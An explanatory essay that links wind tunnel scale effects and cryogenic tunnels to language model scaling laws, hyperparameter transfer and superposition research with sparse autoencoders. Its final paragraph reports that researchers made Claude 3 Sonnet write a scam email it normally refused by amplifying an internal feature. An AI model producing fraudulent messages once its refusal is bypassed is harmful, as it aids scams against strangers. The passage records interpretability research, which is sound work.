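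The C-141 and C-5 wings, however, were too similar to show that the position of the shock mattered. When Cahill and Connor tried the method on a British model with a more modern wing section, the points no longer fell on one curve. The shock moved much more on this wing, so they had to add its position and a fitted constant to the formula. The new version worked for most of the data on all three wings, though one part of the British wing still gave scattered results.

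### The ballast story

Loving's graph of the two shock positions became famous. In *Reynolds Number Effects in Transonic Flow*, a 1988 report for NATO's aerospace research group AGARD, Elsenaar, Binion and Stanewsky joke that the graph "swept through the aerodynamic community like a shock wave". A story also circulated that the predicted pitching moment had been so wrong that the C-141 needed extra weight in its tail.

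Elsenaar repeats this as a story and contrasts it with Loving's own reserve. Loving did not mention ballast. He cautioned experimenters about predicting loads when the flow separates, and wrote that the discrepancy should surprise nobody. Weight in the tail would indeed counter a nose-down moment, as the story implies. But the large error in Loving's comparison occurred above cruising speed, and the pressures at Mach 0.75 had agreed well. His data therefore give no reason to think that the aircraft needed ballast in normal flight.

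Elsenaar also thinks that engineers drew too broad a lesson from the graph. At Mach 0.85 the wing was close to the boundary between flow with little separation and flow with large-scale separation. There, a small change in almost anything can greatly alter the pressures. He argues that engineers should instead measure how the boundary moves as the Reynolds number rises. On a Dutch wing section whose pressures changed as dramatically as the C-141's, the boundary moved in quite a regular way. This makes scale effects look more manageable, but it would not have helped a designer who had put the aircraft on the wrong side of the boundary.

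The graph became standard evidence in arguments for tunnels that could reach the Reynolds numbers of flight, but the campaign for such tunnels predated it. AGARD's experts had begun to discuss one in 1963, according to ETW's *European Transonic Windtunnel Pushes the Limits*.

### Why a cold tunnel works

NACA's variable-density tunnel ran at 20 atmospheres but only about 50 miles an hour, so its dynamic pressure was roughly 0.6 tonnes per square metre. At Mach 0.85 and the same air pressure, the dynamic pressure would exceed 100 tonnes per square metre, which would bend or break a normal model.

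Cooling the gas avoids this. For an ideal gas, the density and the speed at a given Mach number are

ρ = p/(RT) and V = M√(γRT)

Here p is the pressure, T the temperature above absolute zero, M the Mach number, and R and γ constants of the gas. Putting these into the Reynolds number, ρVL/μ, and the dynamic pressure, ½ρV², gives

Re = (pML/μ) × √(γ/(RT))

dynamic pressure = ½γpM²

The temperature has dropped out of the dynamic pressure. If the pressure and Mach number stay fixed, the forces on the model hardly change however cold the gas is, but the Reynolds number rises. Suppose that an operator cools nitrogen from 300 K (27 °C) to 100 K (−173 °C). The density triples. The speed of sound falls by a factor of √3, or 1.73, and the speed of the stream falls with it. The viscosity falls by a factor of about 2.6, because a gas, unlike Reynolds's water, becomes less viscous as it cools. The Reynolds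 number therefore rises by a factor of

3 × 2.6 / 1.73 ≈ 4.5

Mason, in *Transonic Aerodynamics Wind Tunnel Testing Considerations*, uses a simpler rule for air, in which the Reynolds number varies as 1/T^1.4. This gives almost the same answer, 4.7. The fan also needs about 40% less power, since it pushes against the same dynamic pressure at a lower speed, but the operator has to supply large amounts of liquid nitrogen.

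Margoulis had considered cooling only to −20 °C. Kilgore, Goodyer and colleagues (1974), in *The Cryogenic Wind-Tunnel Concept for High Reynolds Number Testing*, developed the idea at Langley for much lower temperatures. NASA then built a pilot tunnel with a test section 34 centimetres square. According to Cold Facts' *wind tunnels* (2008), the pilot tunnel's success led to the decision to build a large one, the National Transonic Facility. France, Germany, Britain and the Netherlands built a similar tunnel in Cologne, the European Transonic Windtunnel (ETW), which has been in full operation since 1995. AIN's *Euro transonic, cryogenic wind tunnel in full swing* (2006) puts its cost at $412 million.

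The figures below for the American tunnel come from NASA's *National Transonic Facility (NTF) Characteristics* and *National Transonic Facility (NTF) Quick Facts*, and those for the European tunnel come from ETW.

| | National Transonic Facility | European Transonic Windtunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Test section | 2.5 × 2.5 m | 2.4 × 2.0 m |
| Mach number | 0.1 to 1.2 | 0.15 to 1.35 |
| Pressure | 1.0 to 9.0 bar | 1.15 to 4.5 bar |
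| Lowest temperature | −157 °C | −163 °C |
| Fan power | 101 MW | 50 MW |
| Highest Reynolds number | 145 million per foot of length | 50 million (whole models), 85 million (half models) |

A model wing with a chord of just over six inches, tested at the American tunnel's limit, would reach the C-141's flight Reynolds number of 75 million.

Aircraft companies pay for many of the tests, and ETW guarantees them confidentiality, so outsiders see only some of the results from these tunnels. One client, quoted in ETW's brochure, reached a Reynolds number of 25 million in low-speed tests for the first time and found "remarkable" effects on maximum lift. This suggests that scale effects continue above the Reynolds numbers of older tunnels, though a brochure is hardly neutral evidence. *Scale Effects on Aircraft and Weapon Aerodynamics* (Haines, 1994), a later AGARD report by one of the two Farnborough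 experimenters, similarly concludes from many published tests that engineers could no longer treat 6 million as adequate. It also reports that at high Reynolds numbers a further increase sometimes made an aircraft's performance worse.

### Changes that only look like scale effects

Raising a tunnel's Reynolds number often changes something else. If an experimenter does not notice the other change, its effect looks like a scale effect. The AGARD reports call this a pseudo-Reynolds-number effect. Possible causes include interference from the tunnel walls, noise, stream turbulence, moisture in the air, and bending of the model.

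Haines gives the example of drag on afterbodies, the tapering rear parts of fuselages and engine housings. In two pressurised tunnels, one in Göttingen and one in Tennessee, this drag appeared to rise with the Reynolds number. Aulehla and Besigk noticed that the pressures on the afterbodies changed by almost the same amount as the pressures at holes in the Göttingen tunnel's walls, which suggested that the tunnel was causing the apparent rise.

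Experimenters measure pressures on a model relative to the pressure of the undisturbed stream, which they determine beforehand in the empty tunnel. Compressing the air changed this calibration, possibly because the boundary layer on the perforated walls became thinner and the holes then took in air differently. The staff had assumed that the calibration would stay the same. The drag of an afterbody is so small that even a slight error in the stream pressure can cause an error larger than the drag itself. When the staff recalibrated the tunnels over a range of Reynolds numbers, the rise in drag almost disappeared.

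Bending is harder to remove by calibration. A nominally rigid wing twists under load, so an experimenter who raises the Reynolds number by compressing the gas also changes the wing's shape. A cryogenic tunnel can separate the two effects. By Mason's rule, cooling the gas from 300 K to 183 K at constant pressure doubles the Reynolds number without changing the load. Doubling the pressure while warming the gas back to 300 K then doubles the load at the same Reynolds number. If the measurements change only in the second step, the cause is bending.

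### Computation and the tunnels of 2026

Engineers can also calculate the flow round an aircraft by dividing the surrounding space into small cells and solving the equations of motion on a computer. They usually approximate the turbulence with a formula, because the smallest eddies are too fine to calculate. In 1997 Elsenaar judged the routine methods fairly adequate for weak shocks but less accurate once the flow separated. They were therefore least reliable in cases like the C-141's wing at Mach 0.85.

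As these programs improved, the tunnel's main role changed. Engineers had used it to predict flight by measuring a model and correcting the result. Increasingly, they use it to calibrate and check a program that they then use to predict flight. They can calculate the flow round the model at the tunnel's Reynolds number, allowing for the tunnel walls and the model's bending, and compare the result with the measured pressures. If the two agree, they run the program for the full-size aircraft.

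The last step is still an extrapolation, since a turbulence formula that works at a Reynolds number of 5 million may fail at 50 million. It is safer than extending a curve, because the program calculates the boundary layer and the shock instead of assuming that old trends continue. A tunnel that reaches the Reynolds number of flight can test the extrapolation directly. Another of ETW's clients said that without the cryogenic tunnel nobody could know where the numerical models stopped being reliable. NASA's *Langley National Transonic Facility* likewise lists validating such programs among the American tunnel's purposes.

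Wind tunnels are still needed alongside computation. Dubois, in *Wind Tunnels Have Future In Digital Age, Europeans Say*, reports broad agreement in Europe that computation is shaping how tunnels develop without making them less important. ETW's *AWATAR pushes the limits of high aspect ratio wings* describes its recent test of a very long, slender, strut-braced wing for Airbus and the German aerospace centre DLR. In late 2025, according to ExecutiveGov, NASA engineers in California tested a 1.2% scale model of a SpaceX Super Heavy booster at transonic and supersonic speeds.

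On July 31, 2026, NASA opened a $57 million wind tunnel at Langley, its first major new one in more than 40 years. WHRO's *'A soaring future'* (2026) gives its top speed as about 117 miles an hour, or Mach 0.15, which is too slow to produce the flow that misled the C-141's designers. Engineers will use the tunnel to study how aircraft and spacecraft move in flight. In one early project, they hope to derive a mathematical model of how RAVEN, an experimental aircraft with dozens of interacting controls, behaves by testing a 28% scale model. NASA is also building the 1,300-pound aircraft itself.

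## Predicting large language models from small training runs

A developer can typically afford to train a large language model only once, so developers choose its size, the amount of training text and many other settings by training much smaller networks first. This is the closest practice in AI to wind tunnel testing, because researchers measure a quantity on small versions of a system and forecast the same quantity for the full-size one. Their forecasts are most accurate for the training loss.

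### A formula for the loss

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that did come next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 networks and fitted their losses with the formula

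L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. Learning theory suggested the three-part form, but the five constants had to come from experiment, as the curve of drag against Reynolds number did.

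Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give constants from a later re-analysis that set out to correct small errors in the original fit: E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085 and β = 0.3658. For Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens, they give

L = 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132 ≈ 2.00

Over 90% of Gopher's predicted loss is E, the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and training data. Most of the rest comes from limited training data, so training on more text would have helped more than adding parameters. For a model with 70 million parameters trained on 5 billion tokens, the predicted loss is 3.31 and E is only 55% of it. E is therefore hard to measure on small models, even though it largely determines the predictions for large ones.

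Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the compute is C ≈ 6ND. With a fixed budget, a larger network has to make do with less text. Minimising the loss under this constraint gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

The constants above give exponents of 0.51 for size and 0.49 for text, so a developer with more compute should increase both in nearly equal proportion.

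### Kaplan and Hoffmann on dividing the compute

Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI had reached a different answer in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained networks of 768 to 1.5 billion weights and found that the loss fell smoothly with size. They concluded that, for compute C, the best network size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text only as C^0.27. With 100 times the compute, a developer who followed them would train a network 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann's rule would increase both tenfold.

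Developers followed the earlier advice and trained most of the next large language models on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own answer by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks than both Gopher and a 530-billion-weight network from other developers. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, only about 0.03 below Gopher's.

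This settled which advice was better but did not explain how careful experiments had produced the worse one. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, and Kaplan's team had not matched this decline to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this idea with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced Kaplan's procedure, then corrected its choices one after another. The table gives the exponent for network size at each stage, and R², which measures how closely the points follow the fitted line (1 is perfect).

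| Procedure | Exponent for size | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure, reproduced | 0.84 | 0.999 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small networks | 0.60 | 0.993 |
| Match the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 | 0.998 |
| Tune the settings for each size, with no decline | 0.50 | 0.997 |

(The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan's published figure included a correction for batch size, the amount of text that a network processes in each step. Without it, their exponent was 0.88.)

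The suspected cause made little difference, and the choices that did matter had distorted the small runs most. Kaplan's team did not count the compute used by the last layer, which turns the network's internal activity into probabilities. This understated the compute by about 10% in the larger networks and about 90% in the smallest. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 3,000 steps, regardless of network size. At their batch size, this warm-up used about 1.6 billion tokens, which is more than the ideal total for training some small networks.

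A scaling law can fit the data closely and still be wrong. The original procedure had the highest R² in the table but gave the wrong exponent. Its errors varied steadily with model size, so they changed the slope of the fitted line without scattering the points around it. Constant turbulence in a wind tunnel can have the same effect.

Pearce and Song attribute most of the discrepancy to how the weights were counted. Kaplan's team had excluded embedding weights, which convert tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small network. When Pearce and Song applied the same count to Hoffmann's formula, over Kaplan's range of sizes, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five networks of 0.8 to 4.6 million weights and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every weight and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. By their analysis, Kaplan's relation is a curve that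 looks straight over a limited range. The two explanations differ on how much counting and tuning each contributed, but in both the error came from the small models.

### How much tuning small networks need

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, asked whether researchers could get a good scaling law from small networks if they trained them well enough. They fitted Hoffmann's formula to networks of 4 to 34 million weights, used networks of 67 and 134 million to make decisions about their method, and kept networks of 268 million for the final test. At each size they tried random combinations of seven hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and batch size. They tried more than 800 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes.

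Taking the best loss from only 4 combinations per size revealed no law. With 16, the results were still too noisy for a reliable fit. A law appeared with 64 but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

Small networks need more searching than large ones because good combinations of settings are rarer for them. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28% chance of finding a combination that good at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. Light tuning makes small networks look worse than they are, which exaggerates the benefit of size. Porian and colleagues had also found that better settings lowered the loss a lot in small runs but only slightly in large ones.

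Lourie and colleagues found that, after thorough tuning, the way they counted the weights made little difference, and each of six methods gave a reasonable law. This contradicts Pearce and Song less than it seems to, because Lourie and colleagues tested forecasts of the loss, while the earlier dispute was about how to divide compute. The loss changes slowly near the best division, so a law may forecast it well and still give a poor exponent.

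The search takes relatively little compute because it uses small networks. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to network size, compute grows with the square of the size. Training one network with a billion weights then takes about as much compute as training 1,024 networks with 34 million weights each, or 65,536 with 4 million each.

Lourie and colleagues are much more cautious about extrapolating far. The final test was at eight times the size of the largest network in the fit, and a trillion-weight network is some 30,000 times that size. When they fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes, the curves agreed near the data but spread apart beyond it, mainly because the estimates of E varied widely. The other two terms can compensate for an error in E in small networks, but they almost vanish in large ones, so nearly the whole error passes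 into the forecast.

They ran into this problem when comparing two transformer designs. "Pre-norm" transformers rescale the network's internal activity before each processing block, and "post-norm" transformers rescale it afterwards. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. In the small runs, pre-norm was easier to tune and performed better over the sizes tested. But when each design had its own E, the fitted curves crossed, and they predicted that post-norm would perform better at sizes not included in the experiment. When both designs shared one E, pre-norm stayed ahead.

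Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because of its results near the data and because it was easier to tune. That seems sensible, but they knew the accepted answer in advance, as Loving had known the C-141's flight results. A question with no accepted answer would be a harder test of their method. They also limit the method to changes in the network or its training, with the training text held fixed.

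The choice of formula adds further uncertainty. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann's formula with a newer one on the same training runs. Both fit one large set of runs almost perfectly, with R² values of 0.995 and 0.998 respectively. But when the researchers extrapolated in network size, Hoffmann's formula had about three times the error of the newer one.

### Carrying the learning rate to a wider network

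Developers can't test 256 combinations of settings on a frontier model, so they need a way to transfer good settings from small networks. Copying the settings directly to a larger network can fail badly. In one experiment in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate shifted roughly tenfold as the width of an image-recognition network (the number of units in each layer) rose from 256 to 8,192. The best rate for the narrowest network worked very badly on the widest.

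The remedy in *Tensor Programs V* is maximal update parametrisation, a set of rules for rescaling a network's starting weights and learning rates as its width changes. The main rule follows from how the sum computed by each unit grows with its number of inputs, n. The unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The starting weights are random, so positive and negative contributions largely cancel, and the sum grows only as √n. But a training step moves each weight in a direction that suits the current input, so the effects of these changes reinforce each other and their sum grows as n.

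Under Adam, a common training algorithm, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at every step. The output of a unit with n inputs then changes by about nη. To keep this change equal at every width, η has to be proportional to 1/n, so a network 32 times as wide needs a rate 32 times lower in its hidden layers. Input and output layers follow different rules. A developer can tune the learning rate on a narrow network, then use these rules to set it for a wide one without further searching.

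In the largest test, the researchers tuned a network with 40 million weights and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The larger network outperformed the published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size, and tuning took 7% as much computation as training. The theory covers changes in width, but the evidence that settings also transfer across changes in depth, batch size and training time was purely experimental.

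This resembles a similarity rule in that the developer, like an engineer matching Reynolds numbers, works out which combination of quantities governs the behaviour and holds it fixed while the size changes. But two dynamically similar flows have the same drag coefficient, whereas the wide network is meant to have a lower loss than the narrow one. The rule carries over only the best settings, so the developer still needs a scaling law to forecast the loss. Froude's method is a closer parallel, because he matched the waves and calculated the friction separately.

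The rule also has weaker foundations. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) called its central idea a heuristic without guarantees and found that its assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. They measured the ratio of how strongly the training steps line up with a layer's inputs to how strongly the weights do. The rule requires this ratio to grow as the square root of the width, but in language models of several widths it soon fell to about 1 and stopped depending on width.

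From then on, each step should change the weights by the same proportion at every width, but the rule makes the change smaller in wide networks. Developers had nevertheless got good results with the rule, provided they also shrank every weight slightly at each step, by an amount that did not depend on the learning rate. Kosson and colleagues showed that this form of weight decay cancels the rule's rescaling later in training and keeps the proportional changes equal. They got most of the rule's benefit by using a stronger warm-up instead.

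Buckingham warned that a similarity argument is only as good as its list of variables. *Tensor Programs V* classed weight decay among the settings that do not transfer. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) proposes transferring an effective learning rate across sizes instead, which depends on both the learning rate and weight decay. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that transfer becomes less robust with weight decay, probably because researchers still do not understand well how to rescale it.

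### The Ling wind tunnel

Developers can also fit scaling laws to the best training settings. The Ling team at Inclusion AI did this for Ling-1T, a language model with a trillion weights, about 51 billion of which are active for each token. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes the method, which the team calls the "Ling Wind Tunnel".

The team first used nearly a thousand small experiments to find how the best learning rate and batch size change with compute. Each wind tunnel test trains five networks of 500 million to 8 billion weights. Fitted laws determine each network's shape, how much text it trains on and its main settings, so engineers cannot accidentally tune one size better than another. To judge a proposed feature, they compare the losses with and without it at all five sizes and see whether the gap widens or closes as compute grows.

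The usual alternative was to test the feature on a single network of 16 billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens. The five smaller runs together used 35% as much compute and are more informative. A test at one network size could miss a trend, just as tests in ordinary air had missed the drag of the Sperry Messenger's fittings.

The Ling team extrapolated the results to about 100 times the compute and used them to design Ling-1T. The team reports that the method can forecast final training loss to within 0.01, which is precise enough to distinguish Gopher from Chinchilla, but it gives this figure for the method in general, not for Ling-1T. Directly checking a chosen feature would require training a second trillion-parameter model without it, which is the kind of expensive run the method is meant to avoid.

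The name "wind tunnel" also slightly overstates what the Ling runs do. A tunnel that matches the Reynolds number of flight reproduces the full-size flow, apart from the tunnel's other errors. The Ling runs are more like tests at five low Reynolds numbers with a line drawn through the results, since they do not reproduce a trillion-weight network in the same sense. The team does control the conditions far better than most early tunnel laboratories did.

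### Abilities that appear suddenly

Low loss matters only insofar as it produces a network that can do what users want, such as answer questions or write code. Networks trained on the same text to the same loss tend to have similar abilities, whatever their size. A developer can therefore often rely on loss to choose the better of two designs, but forecasting what the large network will be able to do is harder.

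In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly as language models grew. On some tasks, models below a certain size scored no better than chance, while larger ones did much better. If performance really does jump this way, small runs show no sign of it, just as Göttingen's low-speed tests showed no sign of the drag crisis.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that the choice of score can create the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the network gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

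| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

Accuracy per token less than doubles from the first row to the last, while the score for whole answers rises about 600-fold. On a test of 500 questions, the weakest network would probably get one right or none, and its developer could easily conclude that it had no ability, even though measuring accuracy per token would have revealed steady progress.

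The objection is correct about cases like this one, but a user who needs all ten tokens right still sees a useless system become a useful one over a fairly narrow range of sizes. To forecast that change, the developer has to find a finer measure that improves smoothly and know how it converts into the score that matters. Such a measure does not always exist. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) note in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that some tasks still improved suddenly when researchers changed the score.

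### Which test scores can developers forecast?

Lourie, Hu and Cho also went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, got worse, rose and then fell, scattered widely or showed no trend.

The results also depended on the details of the experiment. In one comparison, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training collections seemed better for a question-answering task. On another task, scores rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean scaling law in a second, which had used more answer choices, among other differences. The 39% therefore reflects the methods of a particular group of studies, and better measurement could raise it.

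Some of the trouble is ordinary noise in test scores. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) define a test's signal as the gap in score between the best and worst networks of similar compute, and its noise as how much one network's score fluctuates near the end of training. They used networks of 60 to 750 million weights to predict which of 25 training collections would work better at a billion weights. Neither signal nor noise alone was a good predictor of whether a test would rank the collections correctly, but the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with the test's success.

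They also forecast the scores of a 13-billion-weight network from much smaller networks, with an error of about 2 to 3% on four tests, including MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. Averaging a network's scores over several late stages of training improved the forecasts, as did replacing right-or-wrong marks with the probability the network assigned to the correct answer. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that task scores were much noisier than loss in networks of 153 million to 1.5 billion weights. Where the scores showed a clear best batch size, however, it agreed with the best batch size according to loss.

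*Small-to-Large Generalization*, by Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry, compares how the predictions of small and large language models change when the training text changes. The changes usually correlated strongly, often even when the small model's answers were no better than guessing, so a model that performs at chance can still help predict how a larger one will respond. For some training datasets, the correlation was much weaker.

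*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that forecasts a language model's accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on families of language models that were not in its training data. But it was trained on published language models, so these results are little evidence of how well it would predict frontier models that are much larger than any of them.

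All these forecasts become less certain when developers train a model further, after its initial training, to follow instructions or give answers that people prefer. This further training can change test scores greatly while adding almost nothing to the compute used in scaling laws. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore groups language models by the compute used in their initial training and treats later training as a source of variation within each group.

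## Superposition, from toy networks to production models

Scaling laws forecast how well a large network will predict text, but not how it will do so. Researchers who study how networks work internally also start with small models. They used toy networks to work out one of their central ideas, superposition, which is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

### More features than dimensions

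A network's activity at one layer is a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the layer's number of dimensions. If each feature is a direction in this space, a layer with 500 dimensions can hold at most 500 features at right angles to one another. It can hold far more if the directions only have to be nearly at right angles, but then an active feature makes others look slightly active too, which is called interference.

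Interference does little harm if the features are sparse (rarely active), because overlapping features are then seldom active together. Language seems to suit superposition, since most topics are absent from most texts.

Superposition would explain why single neurons, the units of a layer, are often hard to interpret, since several features would share each neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

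### A network that compresses and restores

Nobody had clearly demonstrated superposition in a neural network when Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a toy network for the purpose. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. The input, x, is a list of n invented features. Each is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers and then tries to restore it:

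h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature. The transpose, Wᵀ, reads a feature back by measuring how far h points in its direction. The bias, b, adds a constant to each output, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error of each feature, weighted by the feature's importance.

In one experiment the network had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. At every level of sparsity, a version without the ReLU stored the five most important features and dropped the rest. The network with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five, and the less important ones began to share dimensions first.

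### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case shows why sparsity matters. Suppose two equally important features have to share one dimension, each feature is active with probability p, and the bias is zero.

The network could drop the second feature by setting W = [1, 0], which restores the first perfectly and always outputs zero for the second. The second feature is active a fraction p of the time, and its value is then a random number between 0 and 1, whose square averages 1/3, so the expected squared error is p/3.

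It could also store the features in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1]. The stored number is then x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are right, because the ReLU sets the inactive feature's negative value to zero. If both are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of that smaller value averages 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability p², so the expected loss is p²/3.

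At p = 0.1, representing the features in opposite directions gives a loss of 0.0033, while dropping a feature gives a loss of 0.0333, ten times as much. This advantage depends on the ReLU, without which opposite directions would give a loss of 2p/3, twice the loss from dropping a feature.

The choice becomes less one-sided if the second feature matters less. If its importance is r and the first feature's is 1, dropping it costs rp/3 and storing both costs p²(1 + r)/6. Storing both is cheaper only when

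p < 2r/(1 + r)

For r = 0.1, the boundary is at p = 0.18. The loss of each arrangement changes smoothly with p, but the arrangement with the lower loss switches at the boundary, so the second feature's weight jumps from 0 to −1. A bias would shift the boundary. Elhage and colleagues found similar jumps in trained networks when they varied importance and sparsity, training ten networks at each setting. A researcher who had studied only one side of the boundary would have seen no sign of the behavior on the other, just as someone who measured a sphere's drag only below its critical Reynolds number would have seen no sign of the sudden drop in drag there.

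### Shapes and ratios

With more features, the toy network arranged them in regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues gave it 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and calculated how much of a dimension each stored feature received. The values clustered at one-half for features in opposite pairs, two-thirds for triangles, three-quarters for tetrahedra and two-fifths for pentagons. Opposite pairs persisted over a wide range of sparsity. The researchers thought the geometry almost "too elegant to be true" and suspected that some of it was specific to the toy network.

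Size alone made little difference. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved much like the one with 20 features and five dimensions, once the importances were adjusted for the larger number of features. Doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features stored. When the features far outnumbered the dimensions, their exact number no longer mattered, and sparsity determined how many the network stored per dimension.

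This is close to a similarity law, with sparsity and the ratio of features to dimensions in place of the Reynolds number. An engineer can calculate an aircraft's Reynolds number before it flies, but nobody can yet directly measure the corresponding quantities in a large language model. Its developers know how many dimensions it has, but to count its features or measure how often each is active, they would first have to find the features.

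The list of quantities may also be incomplete. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* that the toy experiments had covered only networks with unlimited training data, and that limited data might matter. Elhage and colleagues had themselves called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Unmixing a one-layer transformer

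To look for superposed features in a language model, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the first one's internal activity. Its encoder turns each pattern of activity into a long list of feature strengths. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild the original pattern. Training minimises

squared error + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

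The second term penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. No one specifies the features in advance.

Bricken and colleagues tried this on a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. Their main autoencoder learned 4,096 features from 8 billion samples of activity. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron matched the feature, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

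Removing the feature made the transformer worse at predicting Arabic text. Holding it at its maximum after the numbers 1 to 10 made the transformer continue in Arabic script. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activity correlated with the first one's at 0.91.

These examples were chosen because they were easy to check, but one of the researchers also rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently had success with the same method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

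Readable features might reflect patterns in the text rather than the transformer's structure. To check, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a new autoencoder. Many of the new features each responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. Training had evidently given the transformer structure that the text alone did not supply.

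The researchers found it harder to measure how much of the layer the features accounted for. When they replaced the layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the transformer kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the layer normally provided. An autoencoder with 131,072 features raised this to 94.5%. The last few per cent may correspond to many rare features that the autoencoder missed.

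The toy network was a poor guide in two respects. Its evenly spaced shapes did not carry over to the transformer, and it could not have shown the clustering found there. In the transformer, features with related meanings and similar effects on the output lay close together, in clusters that split into finer features as the autoencoder grew. The toy network's features did not affect later predictions, so they could not have clustered this way.

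Anthropic's researchers had also hoped to build language models without superposition, in which each neuron would have one meaning. They forced networks to use very few neurons at a time, but the neurons still had mixed meanings. Bricken and colleagues explain this with a single on-off neuron and four features, only one of which is ever present, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the ambiguous neuron is better even though the features never occur together. This advantage comes from the loss used to train language models, and the squared error that the toy network minimised need not produce it.

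### Claude 3 Sonnet

The method might still have failed on a large network, for practical reasons or because large networks work differently. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the activity halfway through the network, and used scaling laws to choose the settings.

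Many readable features appeared again, and they were more abstract than those in the one-layer transformer. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures as well as in text, although the autoencoder had seen only text. Another responded both to insecure computer code and to general discussions of security flaws. Changing a feature still changed the model's behavior. Claude normally refused to write an email asking a stranger for money, but wrote one after the researchers raised a feature for scam emails to ten times its usual maximum.

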